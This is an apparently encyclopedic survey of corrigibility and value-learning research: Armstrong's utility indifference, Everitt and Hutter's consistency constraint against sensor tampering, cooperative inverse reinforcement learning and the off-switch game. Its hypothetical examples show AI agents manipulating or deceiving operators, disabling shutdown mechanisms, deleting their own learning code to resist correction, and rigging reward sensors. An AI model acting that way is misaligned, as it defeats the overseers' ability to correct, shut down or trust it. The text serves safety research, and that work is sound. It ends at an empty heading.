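Manipulation becomes a problem when the system learns by modelling its operators' preferences and tries to act as they intend. It may then rate highly actions that change the operators so that their preferences are easier to fulfil. Soares pointed out that designers cannot simply forbid the system to affect its operators, because every question it asks to clear up an ambiguity affects them in some way. A rule against influence would also prevent the system from learning by asking.

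A system that is still learning its operator's values may also have a reason to deceive the operator. Soares gave the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases, it tells the operator that the friend is safe. If the system judges the operator's preferences only by what the operator observes, it may prefer to abandon the friend.

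Soares saw another problem with asking a system what its operators would want if they had considered more moral arguments. A powerful search for persuasive arguments might find some that caused psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. The operators could try to label each argument as valid or invalid, but they would have to hear it first, and they might label an invalid argument valid if it was extremely persuasive.

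*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* treated the incentive to manipulate operators and the problem of learning values as separate topics. Armstrong's examples suggest they are hard to separate, because the rule an agent uses to learn its values can give it an incentive to manipulate its operators.

In discussing correction, Soares described a problem closely related to the naive Cake or Death problem. He imagined a system that gives high ratings to outcomes full of mechanical imitations of happy people. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and that it would then build fewer imitations. If it can delete the part of itself that learns from the data, deletion may be the action it currently rates highest. Programmers could try to protect that part of the code, but Soares thought they could not rely on this once the system was powerful enough to understand and modify itself.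 He wanted systems that would rate such deletions low even when they were possible, and wrote that nobody yet had a complete proposal for building one.

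## Making an agent indifferent to changes in its values

An agent resists a change in its values if it expects to lose by the change, and tries to bring one about if it expects to gain. Armstrong's second remedy is to add exactly enough reward to cancel the loss, or subtract exactly enough to cancel the gain. The agent then has what he called indifference: its beliefs stay accurate, but it no longer expects to gain or lose by a change in its values.

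Armstrong first developed indifference as a way to keep control of a dangerous machine. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy it if it turns against people. A clever AI would know about the explosives and take control of them, or of the person, before doing anything suspicious.

*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post by Armstrong on the same idea, gives a numerical example in which an AI plans a rebellion and a person has explosives that can destroy it. Leaving the explosives aside, the rebellion has a 1 per cent chance of failing if the AI ignores the person, and a 2 per cent chance if it also has to neutralise them. An ordinary AI would neutralise the person, because the explosives would otherwise almost certainly destroy it. An AI that valued being blown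 up as highly as succeeding would choose the simpler plan of ignoring the person, who could then blow it up.

One reader replied that the AI would still behave well until it had dealt with every other way of stopping it. Armstrong agreed that the explosives were not an ideal example, but thought indifference would have other uses.

### A signal that almost always gets through

To set the two values equal by hand, designers would have to know exactly what the AI wants and what counts as rebellion. Armstrong instead attached the indifference to a simple physical event. In his 2015 description, an off button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets it pass but very occasionally blocks it. The designers then adjust the AI's utility in the worlds where the signal passes. Let $S$ be a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to the random event. For a world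 $w$ in $S$ where the signal passes, the new utility is

$$u'(w)=u(w)-\mathbb E[u\mid S,\text{pass}]+\mathbb E[u\mid S,\text{block}].$$

The utility of every other world stays the same. The correction replaces the average utility of the worlds where the signal passes with the average of those where the event blocks it. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the odds, and the designers can make shutdown almost certain. They have to find $u$ to do this, but they do not have to understand it. Another reader of the post objected that a real AI's utility calculation would probably not be a separate piece of code that anyone could attach a correction to.

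The event must have some chance of blocking the signal, because the formula averages over the worlds where it does. Armstrong suggested using a quantum measurement, whose odds would stay the same however much the AI learned.

The same device could restrain an AI that only answers questions. A process would very rarely erase an answer before anyone read it, and the designers would set the AI's utility when people read an answer equal to its utility when nobody does. The AI would then gain nothing by using its answers to manipulate readers.

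Armstrong gave two reasons against the seemingly simpler approach of making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. That belief is complicated to define in basic terms, and giving a false belief to a potentially superintelligent machine could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. In the forum discussion, he added that the AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. If the supposedly impossible event then happened, the AI would know that it had happened.

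The two methods can still produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proved in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that if an agent cannot influence an event, giving it a fixed reward whenever the event happens makes it act just like an agent that is certain the event will not happen. An AI with Armstrong's correction likewise acts as if the signal will never pass. It might bet everything it owns that the wire will block the signal, even though it knows the wire does so only one time in a million. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) included such bad gambles among their objections in *Corrigibility*.

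### Paying for a change of values

To extend the method to learning, Armstrong replaced shutdown with a change from one utility function, $u$, to another, $v$. A signal tells the agent to change, and again there is a tiny chance that a random event blocks it for good. Write $u\to v$ if the signal gets through and $u\to u$ if it does not. When the change happens, the agent's score becomes

$$U=v-\mathbb E[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb E[u\mid u\to u],$$

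plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The agent calculates both expectations at the moment of the change, and they stay fixed afterwards.

Suppose an office robot scores a point for each box of papers it files. At noon, the supervisor may switch it to dusting, after which it scores a point for each shelf it dusts. It expects to file 10 boxes if it files all day. It can avoid her all morning to prevent the switch, or annoy her to provoke one, but either way it would file one box fewer.

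| Situation | Robot's plan | Score without the correction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects to dust 4 shelves, and she intends to switch it | Let her | 4 | 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 |
| | Avoid her | 9 | 9 |
| It expects to dust 25 shelves, and she does not intend to switch it | Keep filing | 10 | 10 |
| | Provoke a switch | 25 | 25 − 25 + 9 = 9 |

Without the correction, the robot avoids her when dusting would earn it little and provokes her when dusting would earn it a lot. With the correction, leaving her alone scores 10, and either of those plans scores 9, only because it means fewer boxes. Once she has switched the robot to dusting, the two constants no longer affect its choices, so it dusts as many shelves as it can.

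Armstrong's theorem states in general that the agent acts purely to maximise $u$ before the change and $v$ after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The theorem requires that the utility functions be bounded, or at least that the agent be unable to produce unlimited utility.

He built the proof from three lemmas. The agent is indifferent to which new values it receives, provided that influencing the choice neither helps nor harms its present values. The robot therefore has no reason to steer the supervisor towards an easy job. The agent is also indifferent to actions that affect only how well it will satisfy its new values, so the robot will not look for the dusters before noon.

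The agent still plans as if its present values will last. Suppose the robot can file five boxes by hand this morning, or wait for a machine that would let it file eight this afternoon. It knows the supervisor will switch it to dusting at noon. It waits for the machine anyway and files nothing, because the correction credits it with the eight boxes it would have filed if the signal to switch had failed.

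### What an indifferent agent will sacrifice

The correction makes the robot careless about its future work. Suppose it can file an eleventh box by tearing up all the dusters to tie the boxes shut. It will do so, because its score will be 0 − 0 + 11 = 11 even though it will dust no shelves after the switch. It would do the same for a tiny fraction of an extra box. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the new utility function, an argument it credits to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The correction compensates the agent for anything it does to reduce its expected $v$.

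Armstrong accepted that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a little extra value now. He called this a feature of the method, because indifference requires it, but conceded that it might be undesirable. For example, the robot has no reason to lie to its supervisor just to influence its next set of values, but it also has no reason to avoid a lie that would save it enough time to file another box, however badly the lie distorts what it learns from her.

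Indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the machinery that receives the signal. Armstrong noted that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off button if it needed the materials, or build other machines that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues showed that, in their version of the method, an agent writing software for construction equipment would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the equipment obey a shutdown command. Armstrong replied that designers must combine indifference with more active measures, and that a small change to the method might solve some of these problems.

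Their version leaves out the random event, which causes another problem. If an agent gets a utility of 10 from heads and 0 from tails on a coin toss, it can raise its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building an arm that presses its own button when the coin lands tails. Armstrong's original avoids this because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event, and in those worlds the coin has already landed the same way.

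### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned indifference into a set of methods for agents that receive rewards and cannot see the full state of the world. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and two thirds of customers look like their actual age group. A person checks 1 per cent of customers and corrects any mistakes. The robot loses a point for each mistake the person catches and for each identity card it checks itself. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

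The robot expects about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to customers who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. The wristband is supposed to show the robot whom to serve, much as a teacher's answer shows a learner what to value, but the robot controls who gets one.

One solution is to base the reward for drinks on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's card. The robot cannot change this, so it gains nothing at the bar by giving a wristband to a teenager. This solution requires a sensible default policy, such as checking every card, and it prevents people from using the actual wristbands to control the robot. Another solution is to count drinks only for customers whom a person has checked. The robot cannot choose these customers, and the person will have corrected any wrong wristbands.

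The designers can also treat the robot's move from the door to the bar as a change of reward and apply Armstrong's correction. The correction cancels any reward the robot would later get at the bar from having handed out extra wristbands, so at the door the robot tries only to judge ages correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged that this correction is unstable, because an agent could delete it without expecting to lose anything. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward. If the office robot's designers subtracted 99 per cent, its score for switching to four shelves of dusting would be 4 − 3.96 + 10 = 10.04, which would give it a small reason to keep its dusters. But the robot would also have a small reason to seek the switch and to prefer a job that earns more points, which is a weak form of the incentive that indifference was meant to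 remove.

### Later repairs and assessments

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argued that the agent failed to protect the machinery partly because Soares and colleagues had placed its utility function outside the world. Nothing could damage the function there, so the agent had no reason to guard it. Holtman put the reward function inside the world and simulated an agent running a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and loses 2 points for each one it builds after that. It always earns 1 point for an electric car. Without correction, the agent gives up some production to lobby people to delay pressing the button. With a version of the indifference correction, it builds petrol cars until the button is pressed, then switches to electric ones, and never lobbies. Like Dewey's agent, it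 also avoids changes to its reward function that would alter its later choices.

The agent can still be bribed to give up this protection, however. When a visitor offered free petrol cars in return for deleting the correction, the agent refused four but accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000, but Holtman warned that a large penalty would make the agent easier to blackmail and might lead it to devote a lot of resources to defending itself. The correction also fails to cancel side benefits. If pressing or disabling the button happened to raise that step's production by 1 per cent, the agent would do one or the other.

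Jessica Taylor's "causal indifference" (2016) deals with the torn dusters more directly. The agent evaluates each plan both as if it will receive the instruction and as if it will not, and ignores any effect the plan has on whether the instruction comes. With equal weights, keeping the dusters is worth 10 + 4 = 14 to the office robot and tearing them up is worth 11 + 0 = 11. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found that this method, unlike the original, also gives an agent a reason not to build machines that ignore shutdown commands.

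They proved that either method can make an agent safe to shut down, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the person overseeing an indifferent agent will ask it to stop whenever that is better than letting it continue, as far as she can tell. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep her properly informed.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent not try to cause its own shutdown, because it may be good for it to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, a robot that suspects it has misunderstood its supervisor should ask her, but indifference gives it no reason to. As with his first remedy, Armstrong suggested that designers could add a desire to learn, though this would upset the balance. He and O'Rourke hoped that later research would produce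 agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards.

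## Forbidding actions that distort the evidence about values

Indifference changes what an agent can gain from a change in its values. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter instead limited the actions an agent may choose. In their scheme, called value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence of what its teacher wants and may not take actions that would distort this evidence.

A teacher can control such an agent as she would a reward maximiser, by sending a number that reflects how satisfied she is. Its designers don't have to write a utility function by hand. Because the restriction refers only to the agent's own probabilities, they also don't have to work out which limb movements might subvert a sensor. Needing to do that was the weak point of Dewey's answer to the photograph taped over the camera.

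### From the teacher's opinion to the agent's reward

The model covers a single step. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. The teacher, whom Everitt and Hutter call the principal, has a fixed utility function $u^*$ that the agent does not know. She looks at the state and gives it an inner reward, $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent never sees this number. It receives

$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

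where the delusion function $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensors do to the number on the way. Working sensors leave it unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the teacher thinks. In the chess version, the teacher is a judge who gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ predicts events: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent then receives reward $r$. The distribution $C$ is about values. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the teacher's utility function, and adding up the functions that give state $s$ the value $r$ yields

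$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u),$$

the probability that the teacher herself would score the state at $r$.

If the sensor works, the agent receives the reward the teacher gives, so $B$ and $C$ should agree about the reward. They disagree when the agent tampers with the sensor. Suppose the agent has no idea which chess positions are good and considers the three rewards equally likely. $C$ then gives a position a one in three chance of being worth 1, but if the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1.

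The agent learns by applying Bayes' rule to $C$ as if every reward came straight from the teacher. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, it discards each utility function that gives $s$ any other value. This update is wrong if the sensor is rigged, and an agent free to choose any action can benefit from the error.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Without any restriction, the agent values an action at

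$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u u(s)\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s).$$

The machine predicts the state and the reward, works out what it would then believe about the teacher's values, and scores the state by those beliefs.

Everitt and Hutter's chess player, mentioned in connection with Dewey's formula, is an agent of this kind. Recall that the correct utility function, $u_1$, has a probability of 2/3 and gives a lost game −1, while $u_2$ has a probability of 1/3 and gives it 1. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, its belief in $u_2$ becomes

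$$C(u_2\mid \text{loss},1)=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=1.$$

The lost game is then worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 under either function, so the agent loses on purpose.

| Action | Rewards the agent expects to receive ($B$) | Rewards it thinks the teacher would give ($C$) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor working | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | 0 |
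| Lose, sensor working | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 |

Each value in the last column is simply the average of the rewards the agent expects to receive. As noted earlier, this holds in general, because only utility functions that agree with the reward survive it:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r r\,B(r\mid s).$$

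This is the formula a reward maximiser uses. Telling an agent to learn from its reward therefore gives no protection by itself.

### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy was to permit an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. They called such actions consistency-preserving. The agent still uses the same $V$, but picks the best action among those that pass.

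Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails the test, because the agent is certain to receive a 1 but assigns only a one in three chance to the teacher awarding it. The other two actions in the table pass. Their values are 0 and −1/3, so the agent avoids losing. The example has no winning position, but Everitt and Hutter describe the agent as trying to win because it could still win from a neutral position.

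The constraint implies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. For an action that passes, the agent's expected belief in any utility function $u$ after receiving its reward is

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=\sum_r\,[u(s)=r]\;C(u)\,\frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The square bracket is 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The constraint makes $B(r\mid s)$ and $C(r\mid s)$ equal, so they cancel. Each function gives the state exactly one value, so the remaining sum has only one term. The rigged sensor makes $B(r\mid s)$ and $C(r\mid s)$ unequal, because it raises the expected belief in $u_2$ from 1/3 to 1.

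Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to open the fridge should not. Rigging the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The no-wireheading theorem takes one more line. Summing over the rewards first replaces $B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$ with $C(u)$, which leaves

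$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent now ranks states by what it already believes about the teacher's values instead of by the reward it receives, so it gains nothing by changing the reward she sends. It could still rig the sensor if a candidate utility function assigned value to a rigged sensor. Everitt and Hutter covered this exception in their appendix.

Everitt and Hutter explained why an agent that used this last formula directly would go wrong over a longer lifetime. If $C$ stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If the designers updated $C$ after each reward, the agent would have a reason to avoid learning, as Armstrong's naive Cake or Death agent does, or even to remove its ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead values each state by the beliefs it will have after the reward arrives.

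### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter tested the theory on a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the outside world with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The agents considered ten utility functions, built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and gave the simpler ones more weight. They could move directly to any state.

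The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from the states that passed the test, and under most settings of the model, all of these had accurate sensors.

The experiment confirms that the algebra works, but the agent knew from the start what each kind of tampering would do, because Everitt and Hutter calculated $B$ from the exact effect of every sensor setting. A physical robot would have to learn these effects, and the constraint cannot exclude tampering whose effect on the reward the robot fails to predict.

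### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever nobody has tampered with the sensor. If they disagree there, the constraint forbids honest actions too. Everitt and Hutter suggested deriving $C$ from the agent's predictions in a few states that the designers know to be safe. Suppose the designers are sure that the chess player's sensor works in a particular lost position. If the agent predicts a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, then $u_1$ must have probability 2/3 and $u_2$ probability 1/3. The designers couldn't work out these probabilities from a neutral position, because both functions give it 0.

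Each safe state gives one equation for every level of reward, and the designers solve these for the unknown probabilities. With ten functions and seven levels, they need at least two safe states. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough to recover $C$ to high precision. Everitt and Hutter did not know how well this would work if the teacher's real values were missing from the list of candidates, or if the list were infinite.

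The match can also fail because the agent knows something about the supervisor's values that $C$ leaves out. Suppose the office robot has read the supervisor's emails and is 95 per cent sure that she will give a ten to an office with its papers filed. If $C$ is based only on the scores she has sent, the chance of a ten may still be 50 per cent under $C$. Filing the papers then fails the test, although the robot hasn't tampered with anything. This is another form of Armstrong's sophisticated Cake or Death problem, and the solution is again to include in $C$ whatever the emails reveal about her values.

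The constraint is also strict because it applies to every state that an action could produce. If the robot sees a one in a million chance that sweeping will knock its camera loose and leave the reading stuck, the constraint forbids it to sweep. Everitt and Hutter assumed that at least one action would always pass. They asked whether the constraint could be loosened so that the two beliefs had to match only on average over states, or only approximately.

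For a single step, their own equivalence result shows that an approximate match would do little harm. The value of an action is the average reward under $B$, and its honest value is the average under $C$, so a mismatch in state $s$ adds

$$\sum_r\big[B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\big]\,r.$$

If the beliefs may differ by up to 0.01 for each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1, tampering can add at most 0.02, as long as $C$ does not rule out a reward that $B$ predicts. Over a long life, however, these small gains could add up.

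Restrictions on trained systems can likewise block too much or too little. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, observe that practical defences against reward hacking usually keep a system close to a policy known to be safe, which can also prevent legitimate improvement. Their alternative develops the older idea that an agent should optimise its current utility function.

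Everitt and Hutter also assumed that delusion happens only on purpose. Their theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to rig its sensor, so to show that it learns the teacher's real values, they also had to rule out accidental tampering. They argued that subverting a sensor usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent will not make without a reason. This is reasonable for a chess player, but less so for a robot that might unplug a cable because it is in the way. They acknowledged that the agent might still delude itself inadvertently, and that somebody else might tamper with its sensor.

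Everitt and Hutter list a reversed sensor among the settings that pass in the chess example, but by their definition it fails when the agent loses, because the agent would expect a 1 with probability 2/3 and $C$ gives 1/3. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ happened to be equally likely, both probabilities would be 1/2 and the reversed sensor would pass. After a loss, the judge would then send −1, but the agent would read 1 and become certain that losing is good. The agent has no incentive to reverse its sensor, but the constraint would not stop it from doing so.

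### Persuading the teacher

In the model, the teacher cannot change her mind, because her utility function is fixed and she always scores the state correctly. But the delusion function could represent anything that makes the number the agent receives differ from her original opinion, including what happens in her own mind. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) later treated deceived supervisors, improperly influenced supervisors and hijacked channels as forms of a single problem.

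On this reading, the constraint rules out a good deal of manipulation. Suppose the office supervisor is equally likely to want papers filed or left alone, and would give a filed office a ten in the first case and a zero in the second. The probability of a ten under $C$ is therefore 50 per cent. If the robot files the papers and threatens her, it expects a ten for certain, so the threat fails the test. If it spends a week persuading her that filing is best, raising the chance of a ten to 90 per cent, the persuasion fails too. The robot only has to compare two probabilities, so it doesn't need a definition of a threat or of undue persuasion.

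For this rule to work, the robot must foresee its effect on the person teaching it. If a robot's friendly manner gradually makes her more generous, but its model of her leaves that effect out, the rule will not forbid the behavior.

The rule also allows influence that keeps the odds the same. Armstrong's example of a machine that rewires people to give the opposite answer is the human counterpart of the reversed sensor, and the rule allows it when the two answers are equally likely. In a model with one action, the robot cannot use what it learns, so it gains nothing from the rewired answer. A robot with later decisions to make could gain from that answer, as in Cake or Death.

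The constraint can also forbid honest teaching. If the robot knows that showing the supervisor how filing works would make her more likely to give a ten, the constraint rules out the demonstration for the same reason it rules out persuasion. Hibbard's filter had a similar fault, though it ruled out only changes that raised people's ratings, while this constraint rules out predictable changes in either direction. The designers could avoid the problem by defining the supervisor's true values as those she would hold once she understood filing. $C$ would then already account for the demonstration's effect. But the designers would have to decide which changes of mind count as understanding, which the mathematics does not help them do.

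### Learning from what the teacher does

Everitt and Hutter thought that inverse reinforcement learning, at least in its simplest forms, had the same weakness. A learner that watches its teacher instead of receiving scores can still arrange what it sees so that the evidence favours an easier goal. They also included apprenticeship learning, in which the learner can ask the teacher what to do. To fit both into their model, they replaced the reward with the teacher's action or the action she recommends. $C$ must then specify the probability that a person with a given utility function would act or advise that way.

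For example, the office robot might lock the filing cabinet and watch the supervisor leave her papers on the desk. If its model of her leaves out the lock, it will conclude that she likes them there. The constraint would forbid locking the cabinet, because the robot can predict that the papers will then stay out whatever she wants, while $C$ still assigns a probability of one half to her putting them away. Everitt and Hutter expected their construction to extend to such learners but left the proof for later work.

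### Agents that act more than once

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. Their agent has a separate component, the reward predictor, that learns what people want from the data they supply. In the notation above, let $D$ be the data so far, $D'$ the data still to come, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $R$ a candidate reward function. A policy passes their "corruption test" if, for every $R$,

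$$C(R\mid D)=\sum_{D'}B(D'\mid D,\pi)\,C(R\mid D,D').$$

The left side is the reward predictor's current belief in $R$. The right side is what the agent expects that belief to become if it follows the policy.

In their report's example, an AI runs a city and learns residents' preferences through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves everything it does. Suppose the reward predictor assigns a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that everything the AI does deserves the maximum reward. If the AI expects its own votes to raise this to 90 per cent, a plan to cast them fails the test.

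Everitt and Hutter count influencing the human as a way of corrupting the data, along with interfering with the channel. In one of their examples, a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a question phrased so that she will almost certainly answer "paperclips". Her answer would mislead a reward predictor that took it at face value, but a more intelligent predictor would account for the question having only one plausible answer, and would learn nothing from her reply.

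They proved that the test removes what they call the direct incentive to corrupt data. If two policies lead to the same actions and observations but produce different data for the reward predictor, and both pass the test, the agent values them equally. The agent may still corrupt the data for some other reason. For example, if a robot cuts the supervisor's cable because it needs the wire, the reward predictor's belief does not change, so the policy can pass. The robot has a reason to leave the cable alone only if it expects the supervisor's future scores to help it.

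Everitt and Hutter also worried that sometimes no policy would pass. The robot that has read the supervisor's emails has this problem if its reward predictor lacks the information in them, because almost any honest way of asking her will move the predictor's belief in a direction the robot can foresee. They suggested comparing the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy, such as asking her the same neutral question every Friday. An honest question then passes, because the default would move the belief just as far. But if the default question is a leading one, the robot is allowed to lead her just as much.

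Another option is to merge the agent and the reward predictor into a single Bayesian reasoner that treats the teacher's reward function as a hidden fact. The reasoner's expected future belief always equals its present one, so every policy passes the test and the designers can leave it out. Everitt and Hutter noted that full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable, and that engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate parts. They thought it was unclear which of the two designs would be easier to build.

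## Treating human preferences as fixed and hidden: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A group at Berkeley that included Russell had already built a research programme on the idea that a teacher's reward function is a hidden fact. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, called CIRL, in which a human and a robot work for the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

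"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) aimed to correct two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own may try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for her. The method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, whereas someone who wants a robot to learn would show it where she keeps the spare coffee and answer its questions. In CIRL, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of how to do that.

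### A parameter that no action can change

The game has a set of world states $s$, actions $a^H$ for the human and $a^R$ for the robot, and a rule for how the next state depends on the present state and both actions. The reward is $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where the parameter $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. A single random draw at the start determines the first state and $\theta$. Both players know the odds of this draw, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

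$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Everything inside $R$ has a time subscript except $\theta$. The robot can change the office, the supervisor's mood and the words she types, because these all belong to the state, but it cannot change $\theta$. If it talks her into praising clutter, the game still scores the cluttered office by the preferences drawn at the start. The robot also knows that it caused the praise, so the praise is weak evidence about $\theta$. It can change its own belief about $\theta$, but a less accurate belief would only lead it to choose actions that score worse under the true $\theta$.

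A robot that reasons correctly in this game therefore satisfies Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics without a special rule. Abel and colleagues achieved much the same result by making the correct utility function part of the hidden state. CIRL adds a human who chooses her actions knowing that the robot will learn from them.

Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard. Since $\theta$ is the human's only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one for a single planner, with one hidden state for each combination of $s$ and $\theta$. The robot then needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But the planner chooses both players' strategies in advance, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow a strategy.

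### Teaching with paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is a robot that helps someone make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items first, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

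The robot does best by acting on its average estimate of $\theta$. It makes staples if the average is below 4/9, paperclips if it is above 5/9, and some of each in between.

Suppose her true $\theta$ is 0.49. If she thinks only about her own two items, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to behave this way will conclude that $\theta$ is below a half. Its average estimate will be 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more.

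In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. At the lower limit, 92 staples from the two players are worth 51, the same as the mixture. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, this strategy raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because she usually has a clearer preference. The example matters more for showing that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody set these as goals.

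Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared ways of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human first steered a robot around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. The robot then started from a random place and steered itself. The value of an area depended on either three or ten features, and they tested each version with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters.

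An "expert" demonstrator maximised its own reward, typically by going straight to the best area and staying there. An "instructive" one accepted less reward to show the robot more of what was valuable, for example by visiting a second good area. The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. The robot lost less reward when it steered itself, and it estimated both the rewards and the behaviour they would produce more accurately.

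This experiment tests teaching rather than manipulation. The robot only watched during the demonstration, so it could not influence its teacher, and the teacher was a program with fixed preferences.

### Why the robot would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows $U$.

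Suppose the office robot is deciding whether to throw out a stack of old papers. There is a 0.6 probability that the supervisor would be glad to lose them, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that she needs them, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits, she will allow the action in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

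Waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than deciding without her, because

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb E[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of letting her choose once $U$ is known, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The argument depends on her choice being informed. If the robot treated shutdown as a random event, it would have no reason to leave the switch connected.

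This robot prefers that the supervisor switch it off if the action would be bad for her, whereas an indifferent agent has no preference about being switched off.

The result would change if the robot were rewarded according to her later rating. Suppose it can first persuade her that a modern office has no paper. She would then rate throwing out the stack at +10, whether or not she had needed it.

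| Plan | Value by her original preferences | Value by her later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 6 | 6 |
| Persuade her, then propose it | −2 | 10 |

A robot rewarded according to her later rating will persuade her, because persuading her is worth 10 and waiting is worth 6. In the Berkeley game, persuading her is worth −2, because she would then approve the action in both cases and the robot would lose the information that made waiting worth 6. The strongest argument for the Berkeley approach is that fixing $\theta$ removes the reward for changing her mind, and uncertainty about $\theta$ gives the robot a reason to protect her judgment.

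The argument assumes that her preferences stay fixed, that she knows them and that her behaviour reveals them. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell discussed how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once. If $\theta$ describes her general welfare, it may well be fixed, but she is unlikely to know it fully, and its connection to her behaviour may be very complicated. If $\theta$ describes how she feels from day to day, her behaviour reveals it better, but it is no longer fixed.

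### When preferences change

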